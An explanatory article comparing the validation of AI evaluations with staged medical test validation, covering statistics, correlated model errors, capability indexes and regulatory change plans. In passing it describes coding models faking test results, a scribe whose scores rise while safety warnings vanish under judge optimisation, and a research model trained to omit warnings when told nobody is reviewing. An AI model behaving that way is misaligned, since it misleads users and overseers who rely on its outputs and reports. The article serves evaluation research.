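# Can AI evaluations be validated the way medical tests are?

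## How medical tests are validated, and what the stages take for granted

An AI evaluation runs an AI model on set tasks or situations and scores the result to support a claim about what the model can or will do. Some evaluations measure capability. For example, a tester gives a language model a few hundred programming problems, runs each program it writes against hidden checks, and reports the share that pass as evidence of how well the model can code. Other evaluations measure behaviour. Hospitals now use AI scribes, which turn a consultation into a clinical note. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A behaviour evaluation would give the scribe many consultations containing such an instruction and count the notes that leave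 it out.

Either score matters only if it correlates with something outside the test, such as how well the model performs for programmers or patients. Medical researchers face the same problem with blood tests and scans, and they address it in stages. They start by checking whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and end by checking whether people who receive the test live longer. Several writers now propose holding AI evaluations to a similar standard.

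### The terms

A reference standard is the best available way to find out whether a condition is present. For a suspected tumour, it is usually a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, so a test with 95% specificity flags 5% of people without the condition.

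Researchers report both figures because a test can often agree with the reference standard and still be useless. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output. The judge misses five unsafe notes out of 100 and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them and its sensitivity is also 90%. If only five are unsafe, it has missed them all and its sensitivity is zero. The result was similar in a paediatric evaluation they cite, where judges asked for a pass-or-fail verdict approved 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

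For language models, the reference standard is itself often in doubt. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists standards ranging from diagnosis codes already in patient charts to the consensus of an expert panel, and notes that free text may have no single correct version. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applying the same guidelines reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement was used as the reference.

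Claims about a test fall into three broader categories. A test has analytical validity if it accurately and repeatably measures the quantity it directly targets, as when a laboratory gets the same protein level twice from one blood sample. Scores from AI judges can fail at this level. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which a judge confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another, with nothing else changed. A test has clinical validity if its result is associated with the condition or outcome of interest, which for an AI evaluation means behaviour or harm in use. A test has clinical utility if acting on its result leaves people better off than not testing, so even an accurate test has no clinical utility if doctors can do nothing for the patients it identifies.

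### The five phases

The staged scheme used here comes from *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, a 2001 commentary by Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues. They had in mind the Early Detection Research Network (EDRN), which the US National Cancer Institute had set up to coordinate work on biomarkers (measurable signs of disease, such as a protein in the blood). The scheme's five phases run from the weakest evidence for a marker to the strongest.

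In phase 1, researchers look for candidate markers of cancer. They take tumour tissue at diagnosis, before treatment can alter it, and compare it with non-tumour tissue from the same patients and from people without cancer. They may measure thousands of genes at once, so some will separate the two groups by chance. Pepe and colleagues therefore advise a confirmatory study on new specimens. A marker goes on to the next phase if it ranks high among the candidates and still separates the groups in the confirmatory study.

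Doctors cannot take organ tissue from healthy people as a routine screen, so in phase 2 researchers develop an assay, a standard laboratory measurement, that works on blood or urine. They then test whether it distinguishes people with established cancer from people without it. Ideally, they decide in advance the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-positive rate they will accept. The marker passes if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its sensitivity is too low or its false-positive rate too high. The assay must also give the same result when repeated in the same laboratory or in another one. Because the cancer patients in the study already have established disease, passing this phase does not show whether the marker can detect cancer early.

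Researchers answer that question in phase 3 with stored blood from apparently healthy people whom they then followed for years. They test the old samples from those who developed cancer and from comparable people who did not. Pepe and colleagues did this for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. With the threshold set so that 5% of men without cancer tested positive, PSA detected roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years before diagnosis and 40% four years before. A marker shows little promise if its levels in the two groups diverge only just before diagnosis. If they diverge months or years earlier, the marker can go on to phase 4 once researchers have fixed the threshold for a positive result.

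In phase 4, researchers screen living people from the population that a programme might serve, and send those who test positive for a definitive diagnosis. They want to know how many cancers the screen finds, what kinds they are, and how many healthy people it sends for needless procedures. They cannot measure sensitivity in this phase, because a biopsy is invasive and doctors cannot ethically perform one on someone who tested negative, so cancers among the negatives go undetected. Suppose that researchers screen 10,000 people, 300 test positive, and biopsies confirm 40 cancers. The detection rate is 0.4% and the false-referral rate is 2.6%. Sensitivity is 40 divided by all the cancers in the group, including any among the 9,700 people who tested negative. It would be 80% if the screen missed 10 cancers and 50% if it missed 40, and the data are consistent with both. Some missed tumours will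 become apparent later, and the researchers should watch for them. To justify a larger trial, the screen should find tumours that doctors can treat, without too many false referrals.

Phase 5 is a randomised trial in which researchers assign people to screening or no screening and compare deaths. Early detection can fail to help if the treatment doesn't work on the tumours found, if people don't follow up a positive result, or if the screen finds cancers that would never have caused trouble. In 2001 Pepe and colleagues cited prostate screening as a test widely used without firm evidence of net benefit.

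Such trials are enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from the cancer, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers must observe about 650 deaths. If screening really does cut deaths by 20% and the two groups are equal in size, about 361 of those deaths should occur without screening and 289 with it, a gap of 72. If screening did nothing, chance would still produce gaps, with a standard deviation of about 25 (the square root of 650), so statisticians would count a gap as significant only above about 50. With a real 20% reduction, the observed gap would exceed 50 about four times in five. With only 160 deaths, the trial would miss the same benefit about seven times in ten. Few participants die of any one cancer during a trial. If 3 in 1,000 did, observing 650 deaths would take more than 200,000 participants.

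Pepe and colleagues offer the order of the phases as a guide and call the process "not necessarily linear". Some markers can start at phase 2 or skip it, and researchers may go back to look for a better marker after a late result. They can also use computer models of the disease between the last two phases, as a "phase 4.5", though only a randomised trial is conclusive. Pepe and colleagues left acceptable error rates to panels of experts, because the rates vary with the cancer and the setting.

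### The corresponding AI studies

Taking the evaluation as the test and the model, or a piece of its output, as the patient gives the following correspondence.

| Phase | Medical study | Corresponding AI study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumour with normal tissue to find candidate markers | Try many candidate tasks on models known to have a fault and on similar models without it; keep the tasks that separate them |
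| 2 | Run a fixed assay on people with and without established cancer | Fix the tasks, instructions and scoring rule; repeat the runs; estimate sensitivity and specificity on models or outputs whose condition is known, including models deliberately trained to have a fault |
| 3 | Test stored blood from people who later developed cancer | Run the evaluation on archived models, some of which later caused harm in use, and see whether their earlier scores differed |
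| 4 | Screen a population and investigate the positives | Evaluate new models or live outputs as they arrive, investigate the flags, and count confirmed problems and false alarms |
| 5 | Randomise people to screening or none and compare deaths | Randomise sites or products to decisions made with or without the evaluation, and compare harm to users |

Medical AI researchers already run phase 2 studies in nearly the same way as medical test researchers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) calls its AI judge the "index test", the medical term for the test under study. The reference standard was the majority view of three physicians, who saw the case and the response but not the model's identity or the judges' labels. The investigators assembled an extra set rich in positive cases, without looking at the judge's labels,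 to have enough failures to estimate sensitivity. They also had a judge from a different model family score the same material.

Phase 4 has a counterpart in product testing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) sets out a sequence that starts with the general model and moves to the finished product, often ending in staged rollouts, clinical pilots or silent shadow trials, in which a system runs alongside ordinary care without affecting it. AI testers have an advantage over cancer researchers here because reading unflagged notes harms nobody, and Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of these notes. If the 10,000 screened patients above were notes, reviewers could read 970 of the 9,700 unflagged ones. Four bad notes in that sample would suggest about 40 missed overall and a sensitivity near 50%, although an estimate from four cases is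 rough. This method works for single outputs, but validating a whole model is harder because no reviewer can test it in every situation it will face and confirm that a pass was correct.

Phase 5 evidence is scarce even for AI used in medicine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 29 researchers, where participants observed that developers and hospitals rarely assess AI systems by whether patients do better. A trial of an evaluation would be a step beyond a trial of a medical AI product, because it would have to show that using the evaluation's score to make decisions reduced harm.

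### Four assumptions

The phases depend on a lasting population. Pepe and colleagues want the people in the later studies to represent those whom a screening programme would serve, and the results are useful because that population will still exist when the study ends. A test's sensitivity in one group of men is a fair guide to its sensitivity in the next. AI models do not form a population like this. A few companies make the prominent models, many of them are closely related, and new ones soon replace them.

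The stages also assume that the subjects stay the same kind of thing. Blood samples taken ten years ago are informative about today's patients only if the disease and the marker still behave as they did then, and Pepe and colleagues warn that treatment or unusually intensive screening can break this condition. An AI model stays the same only within a single version, meaning one fixed set of trained weights. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) contrasts "locked" medical AI, which gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use, with adaptive AI that developers update version by version. When an updated device scores higher on new test data, the model may have improved or the data may be different. Suppliers of general-purpose models create a further difficulty when they update a model without changing the product's name.

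The outcome also has to occur and be recorded. Doctors diagnose cancers, and registries record them. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an American surgical risk calculator built from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. Researchers could check its predictions because the hospitals had recorded who died or had complications. Even a fairly common disease requires many subjects. EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design* puts the incidence of colon cancer in a screening population at about 0.5%, so researchers must enrol 20,000 people to obtain 100 cancers. Some of the AI harms that most concern evaluators have never happened, and others could happen without anyone noticing. A researcher may then have to measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for an outcome too rare, slow or dangerous to observe.

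Finally, the phases rest on the assumption that the test does not shape its subjects. Measuring PSA does not change how much of it a tumour releases. But AI developers may train a model on a test's content, or try many versions and keep the one that scores best. Both are forms of training pressure, in which a test's content or results shape the model being tested. In the scribe example, a judge whose scoring criteria omit follow-up instructions will pass a note that lacks the chest-pain warning. If the team keeps whichever instructions to the scribe earn the highest scores, notes can omit the warning more often even as scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues conclude that a judge used in this way has become part of the treatment, and that any change it drives needs a separate test on cases not used in development.

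### Views on borrowing from other fields

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for learning from older testing regimes, using medicines, aircraft and cars as examples. They recommend that evaluators measure what matters in real use, keep revising their measures, and build institutions to do the work. They take drug regulation as their model for combining tests before release with monitoring afterwards. For example, reports to a vaccine incident database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and led to adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. They also recognise that generative AI systems differ from these products. The systems are open-ended by design, the same input can produce different outputs, and people may form long relationships with them, with risks that change over time.

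The workshop participants also wanted phased testing modelled on drug trials. Bürger and colleagues accept the comparison as a rule of thumb but caution against taking it too far. A drug has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system can change through updates, retraining or a shift in the data it receives. They do not rule out trials, since doctors can establish that a drug works without knowing how, and the same holds for software. But this instability makes a trial harder to design and its result harder to interpret. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, likewise call the analogies with clinical research and aviation imperfect. Capability changes quickly, which makes an audit before release "a moving target", and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint. They still regard both fields as useful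 examples of independent review and mandatory disclosure.

These warnings mostly compare the AI system to a drug. If the evaluation is instead compared to a medical test, the model is the patient, and the difficulty is that it may be a different model by the time the result comes back. *Model Medicine* (2026), which proposes a clinical framework for diagnosing and treating AI models, points out that models have an advantage over human patients because they can be copied exactly. An experimenter can alter one copy, leave another alone, and attribute any difference to the alteration, whereas a clinical trial needs many patients to average out their differences. The proposal is conditional on valid diagnostic instruments, and exact copies do not establish that validity, because a flawed evaluation will repeat the same error on both copies.

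## Comparing many models: small, related and short-lived samples

A tester who runs an evaluation on a hundred copies of one model gets a hundred results but, for many purposes, has studied only one subject. Medical researchers rarely have to decide what counts as a subject, because their subjects are people. AI researchers can count either the model or a single use of it as the subject, and their choice determines how large a sample they can get and which claims it can support.

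### Models or uses as subjects

Suppose a software company wants an evaluation to catch coding models that fake their test results. To measure what share of these faulty models the evaluation flags, researchers need a group of them that resembles those the company will encounter later. If the company instead wants to know how often the evaluation catches its current model faking results, researchers need only a random sample of that model's coding sessions, and the company's logs can supply thousands.

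A sample of uses can give a fairly precise estimate. If clinicians find 200 unsafe notes in a random sample of an AI scribe's output, and an AI judge flagged 180 of them, the judge's sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 94%. That estimate applies to later notes from the same version of the scribe in similar clinics. It does not carry over to a competitor's scribe, and someone would have to check it again after the scribe is retrained.

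| What researchers sample | Claim the sample can support | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, sessions or conversations from one model version | How often the evaluation catches that version's bad outputs in similar settings | Whether it works on another version or in a different setting |
| Several versions from one developer | How well the evaluation works on that developer's models | Whether it works on other developers' models |
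| Versions from many developers | How often the evaluation catches faulty models of the kinds sampled | Whether it works on models that developers build by new methods |

A new model has no real uses to sample before its release. A company deciding whether to release it can simulate conversations, but then the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles real use. The company can also rely on the evaluation's record with earlier models, but that means generalizing from those models to the new one, which requires a sample of models.

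The evidence needed also depends on what is being claimed. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, expecting it to do textbook linear algebra as well is a small inference, but concluding that it reasons like an expert mathematician is a much larger one. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for stronger evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured.

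Much of that stronger evidence requires many models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the usual checks with mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers). If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. Otherwise, there is no reason to think the benchmarks measure mathematics in particular. Both checks use correlations across models, so a researcher cannot run them on a single model, however many questions it answers.

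### How much a few models can show

Suppose an evaluation flags all five of the models known to have a fault. If its true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of this result is *s*^5. That chance is 5% when *s* is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, which is the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity. A perfect score on five models is therefore compatible with an evaluation that misses almost half of faulty models.

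The lower bound on sensitivity rises slowly as researchers test more faulty models. Detecting the fault in 14 out of 14 puts the bound at 80%, 29 out of 29 at 90%, and 59 out of 59 at 95%. One miss among 30 would lower it to about 85%. Estimating specificity as precisely takes a similar number of models without the fault. Few developers publish faulty models, so researchers who want 29 of them may have to train models to have the fault.

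These figures assume that the models are independent, and most are not. Developers build new models from old ones, release each in several sizes, and reuse training data. Statisticians handle the same problem when they survey pupils in schools or patients in clinics. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between two members of a family, their effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

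Here *r* measures how much two models from the same family tend to get the same result, either both caught or both missed. At *r* = 0, the models are independent and each counts as one. At *r* = 1, all models in a family get the same result, so 40 models in eight families of five count as eight. At *r* = 0.5, the 40 models count as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13. If the evaluation flags all 40, the lower bound on sensitivity is 93% when they are independent but only about 79% with an effective sample of 13. The second figure is approximate because the formula corrects the variance of an average and does not give exact bounds.

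Testing more models from the same families soon adds little. As the eight families grow, the effective sample size approaches eight divided by *r*, which is 16, and the lower bound never gets above 83%. The same limit can apply to very large collections. Kearns used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for 4,576 open models built on 64 architectures. If the architectures were equally sized families with a correlation of 0.5, the leaderboard would provide about as much information as 126 independent models. Real families are unequal, which usually lowers the figure. A researcher who wants a tighter estimate would do better to add a new family than to test more members of the same ones.

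What counts as one model isn't always obvious. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort and gives all four the same score on its capability index. Testers might reasonably run all four, because a fault could appear only at high effort. But counting them as four subjects would make the sample look bigger without adding another model.

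### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. The average was 42% on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would have given 13%. On HELM it was 60%, against 33% by chance.

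Families explain only part of this overlap. On the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a shared developer raised a pair's agreement by about seven percentage points and a shared architecture by about eight. On HELM, a shared developer added only two points. Accuracy made more difference there: two models each one standard deviation above the average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Sorting models by developer would put a Google model and one from the company Writer in separate families, but the two gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The overlap is greatest among the most accurate models, which are often the ones whose dangers evaluators most want to measure.

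The questions may cause some of the agreement. If one wrong option is tempting, or the answer key is mistaken, unrelated models will tend to give the same "wrong" answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both usually gave it with high confidence. Shared training data, common misconceptions or flawed questions could explain this. The samples were also small, and in one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, the excess agreement was not statistically significant.

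*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to allow for tempting wrong answers. It takes the questions that at least one model of a pair gets wrong and measures the share on which both give the same wrong answer. It compares this with the share expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. Suppose each model gets 40% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16% of questions and at least one on 64%, so both would be wrong on a quarter of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, the expected share of matching wrong answers is 12.5%. If a pair's share is well above that, the two models have something in common that the questions do not explain.

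Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, because a mistake counted as correct whenever both models had made it. The effect was stronger when both models came from the same developer. Adding a second judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but both judges may still miss the same unsafe answer.

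None of these studies estimates the *r* that a validation study needs. They measure agreement on exam questions, and two models that choose the same wrong answer in chemistry might respond differently to a test for deception. Researchers can avoid guessing *r* by resampling whole model families. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models from 23 families. In one task, the model reads a series of letters and must report when the current letter matches the one two places back. The models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

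Hou and colleagues tested how much that gap depended on the choice of models. They drew 23 families at random from their list, allowing repeats and keeping all the members of each, and recalculated the gap, repeating the process 5,000 times. The gap was 26 percentage points, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values ran from 16 to 34 points. Removing any single family left the gap between 23 and 27 points. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same weakness in another open model from a similar family. There is much less reason to expect it in the closed models of the largest companies, which the study did not include.

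### Factor analyses and capability indexes

To find out what benchmarks measure, many researchers already treat models as a sample. They tabulate the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between benchmarks. Psychologists developed the method for human test scores. Its best-known result is a general factor of intelligence, inferred from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others.

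Kearns describes the early work on language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed only 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few cases. Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They could not fit a standard theory of human abilities to the data. The data instead fitted a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variation in scores, together with a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

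More recent analyses also find a large general factor but differ on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variation. It also reports correlations from as few as five models. With five independent models, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.96, so it provides almost no information. The analysis of 156 models is more reliable, and its sample meets the minimum of 100 models that the paper adopts for factor analysis. But if the models came in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they would provide only as much information as 52 independent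 models.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds more factors, splitting the broad "reasoning" and "language understanding" of earlier studies into several narrower skills, such as understanding long documents, that vary separately across models and tasks. The number of factors may depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include. If they include both tiny models and the largest ones, the largest will score higher on nearly every benchmark, and a general factor will appear even if the benchmarks test quite different skills.

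Kearns makes this objection with the largest sample of the group, 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and models with more parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) tended to score higher on it. Kearns argues that this general factor is largely a stand-in for size. People have no comparable design setting, so psychologists had no reason to include one in their method. Kearns therefore fitted a version in which size influences the factors and scores can follow an S-shaped curve, flat near the level of guessing and again near a perfect score. This version produced two large factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third with 14%.

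The change from straight lines to curves, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted the curved version without size, its three main factors explained nearly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The new method was not significantly better than an existing one at predicting scores on a set of puzzles it had not seen, which is the test that matters most for validation. Its average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the existing method, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Kearns also notes that these puzzles do not assess safety, so we cannot tell from this study whether evaluations for dangerous behaviour would show the same pattern.

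Kearns questions whether models should be treated as a population at all. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make the published ones a selected sample. The mix of models also changes much faster than human abilities do, and factors found in one year's models may not reappear in the next year's. Hou and colleagues predicted each model family's scores from those of the other families. Grouping the tasks as psychologists do, into working memory, social reasoning and so on, gave no reliable advantage over random groups of the same size. Categories that benchmark designers borrow from human psychology may therefore not describe models.

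The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea of a general factor. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks and covers 168 models, each with results on at least four of them. According to Epoch AI, the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models that took it and gives models more credit for success on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. All the scores are calculated jointly, so adding new models or benchmarks can slightly shift an old model's score without any retesting. The set of benchmarks also changes quickly. In July, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, after adding nine the month before, and that seven of the latest additions feed into the index.

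The index is useful for comparing models, but its single score can mislead about particular skills. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. An evaluator worried about a specific danger, such as help with cyberattacks, would need evidence about that skill as well as the general score.

### Measurement without a reference population

Some medical measurements compare a patient with other people. A bone density score, for example, shows how far a patient is from the average healthy young adult. A blood glucose reading instead gives the amount of sugar per litre of blood, which would mean the same if nobody else had ever had the test. The Epoch index is like the bone density score, but José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should be more like the glucose reading.

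*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes measuring a model's ability against the demands of tasks. It rates each question on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge the question requires or how difficult the reasoning is. It then plots the model's success rate against the level of demand. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. This result does not depend on other models, so testers can profile one model without a sample of others, and the profile does not change when a competitor releases a better model. The ratings can also help predict success on a new task, once someone has rated its demands.

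Scoring a model this way doesn't require a reference population, but validating the scale still does. Researchers have to show that the ratings predict success, and a scale that works on today's models may fail on one with different strengths. AI abilities are often uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image. If a model's success does not fall steadily as the rated demand rises, a single level will describe it badly. The approach also suits abilities better than inclinations. A tester can rank tasks by how much knowledge they need, but there is no obvious scale of demand for whether a model will choose to deceive its user. Any scale also needs enough tasks at the levels where new models succeed about half the time, and such tasks have become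 difficult to provide as models improve.

### Replacement, and a test that models outgrew

Leading models do not usually stay in the lead for long. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but the 17 leading models that Epoch AI counted from February 2024 to June 2026 had a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counted a new leader whenever the top estimated score rose, however slightly. The gap between top models can be tiny. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29, and their uncertainty ranges almost coincide. If Epoch AI had counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would have been moderately longer.

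Medical validation takes far longer than seven weeks. Pepe and colleagues used blood that donors had given up to four years before their cancer diagnosis. At the recent pace, the index would have about 30 new leaders in four years. Even a one-year study of the current leading model would probably finish after seven more models had taken the lead. Applying its results to the new leader would require evidence that forecasts carry over from one version to the next.

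However, people keep using a model after others overtake it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a July 2026 paper, still used GPT-4.1 15 months after the model's release. Companies that build a product around a model often have reasons to keep it, such as cost or the work of testing a replacement, and people can keep running an open model for as long as they have a copy. A result that arrives after a year may therefore still matter to many users, even if it comes too late for the decision to release the model.

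AI studies may also need less time than medical ones. A tumour takes years to grow, but a popular model can hold a million conversations in a day. If one in 100,000 conversations contained a harmful reply, that model would produce about 490 such replies in seven weeks. If researchers could recognise these replies, they could estimate, before another model took the lead, how many of them an evaluation catches. But all 49 million conversations would come from a single version, so they would not help with claims about models in general.

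The tests can go out of date as well. The OpenLLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025 because, as Kearns reports, its organisers thought its six benchmarks no longer tested the abilities that were improving. A more recent case involves METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. METR sorts tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The method resembles the one Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose, since it measures models against tasks and needs no reference population of models.

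In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR could not be more exact because only five of its 228 tasks were that long, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Five tasks are too few to determine the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If a model completed three of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A more capable model might also score "at least 16 hours", and the test would give little indication of how much better it was.

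Laboratories have this problem when a blood sample contains more of a substance than their equipment can measure, and they solve it by diluting the sample and measuring again. METR has no equivalent for a model, so it has to find longer tasks, and establishing the length of just one can take a skilled person several working days. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents could complete reliably grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour within a year. METR's figure of 16 hours is much higher because it is for tasks completed only half the time. With a threefold rise in a year, even a test's hardest tasks would soon be too easy unless its makers kept adding harder ones.

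### Plans for changing products

Medical regulators already deal with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers that regularly retrain their software would therefore have to apply often. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

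A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, and wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan would specify where the new images come from, how the company will retrain the software, and which separate set of scans it will use for testing. It might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. The company could release an update only if it met these requirements. The FDA expects the planned changes to be few and specific, and they must keep the device within its intended use.

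AI developers could adopt much of this for updates to a product with a narrow purpose. A company that retrains its scribe on consultations from a new specialty can specify in advance which notes it will test, how many missing warnings it will tolerate, and what it will do if the scribe fails. The plan can also require the old and new versions to process the same consultations, so nobody mistakes a change in the test data for an improvement in the scribe.

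A new general-purpose model fits such a plan much less well. Its developer may not know in advance which abilities will improve, and so cannot list the changes or set a limit for each. The model also has no single intended use to define the plan's scope. A scribe company faces the same difficulty when it switches to another supplier's language model, because this changes nearly everything that determines the product's mistakes, even if its name and purpose stay the same.

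The stroke software also has a test that everyone can expect to keep working, which a new AI model may lack. Radiologists can check the software's answers in the same way even if it gets better or worse at reading scans. With a new model, the evaluation itself is in doubt, as METR's was when a model reached the top of the test's range. Meeting the required score would then be weak evidence of safety, even if the developer followed the plan exactly.

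A change control plan for the evaluation may be more useful to borrow. The evaluation's designers could state which models they validated it on and what would make them validate it again, such as a new architecture, a new training method, or a model that succeeds on nearly all the hardest tasks. They might repeat only a small check on known faulty outputs for a routine update, but they would start again from phase 2 for a model from a new family.

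## Laboratory experiments: repeated runs and models built with a known fault

Revalidating an evaluation for each new model family would be a heavy burden if it took as long as a medical study each time. Much of the early work can go faster because testers can copy a model version exactly, run it thousands of times, and compare it with a version that differs in one training step. They can also build a model with a chosen fault and check whether a test detects it.

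### Copies and twins

A patient who takes a memory test twice may remember some of the questions the second time. A language model's weights do not change when it answers, so a tester who clears the conversation can start every run from the same point. Any difference in scores must then come from chance, the grader or the test's set-up.

Twin models, one trained to have a known fault and the other trained without it, help to show what a test responds to. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one pair, the faulty twin learned to leave out warnings of obvious danger when its instructions stated that nobody would review its answers. The other twin was trained on the same kind of questions but learned to give the warning every time. If a test scores the two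 differently, the fault is the most likely reason.

Biologists do something similar with knockouts, animals in which they have disabled a single gene. If brown mice turn white without a gene, that gene probably helps produce the pigment, as *on model organisms 1* explains.

Even these matched models differed in more than the fault. Kane and colleagues gave each faulty model about 7,200 training examples and each control about 3,600, partly because the faulty models also needed examples of when to behave well. A test that reacted to the amount of extra training could therefore tell the faulty models from the controls without detecting the fault.

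### Runs, graders and set-ups

An evaluation has analytical validity only if another tester can get much the same score from the same model. The score can change between runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It can change with the grader, since two graders may judge the same answer differently. It can also change with the set-up, which includes the tools, the time limit and the software that connects the model to the test. If these sources of variation are independent, and a tester averages *k* runs with one grader and one set-up, then

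variance of the score = (variance between runs) / *k* + variance between graders + variance between set-ups.

Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 200 tasks. Its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and averaging 25 runs cuts that to 0.7. If scores also vary between graders and between set-ups, with standard deviations of 4 and 10 points, the total standard deviation falls only from 11.3 points with one run to 10.8 with 25, so the extra runs make the score look far more precise than it is.

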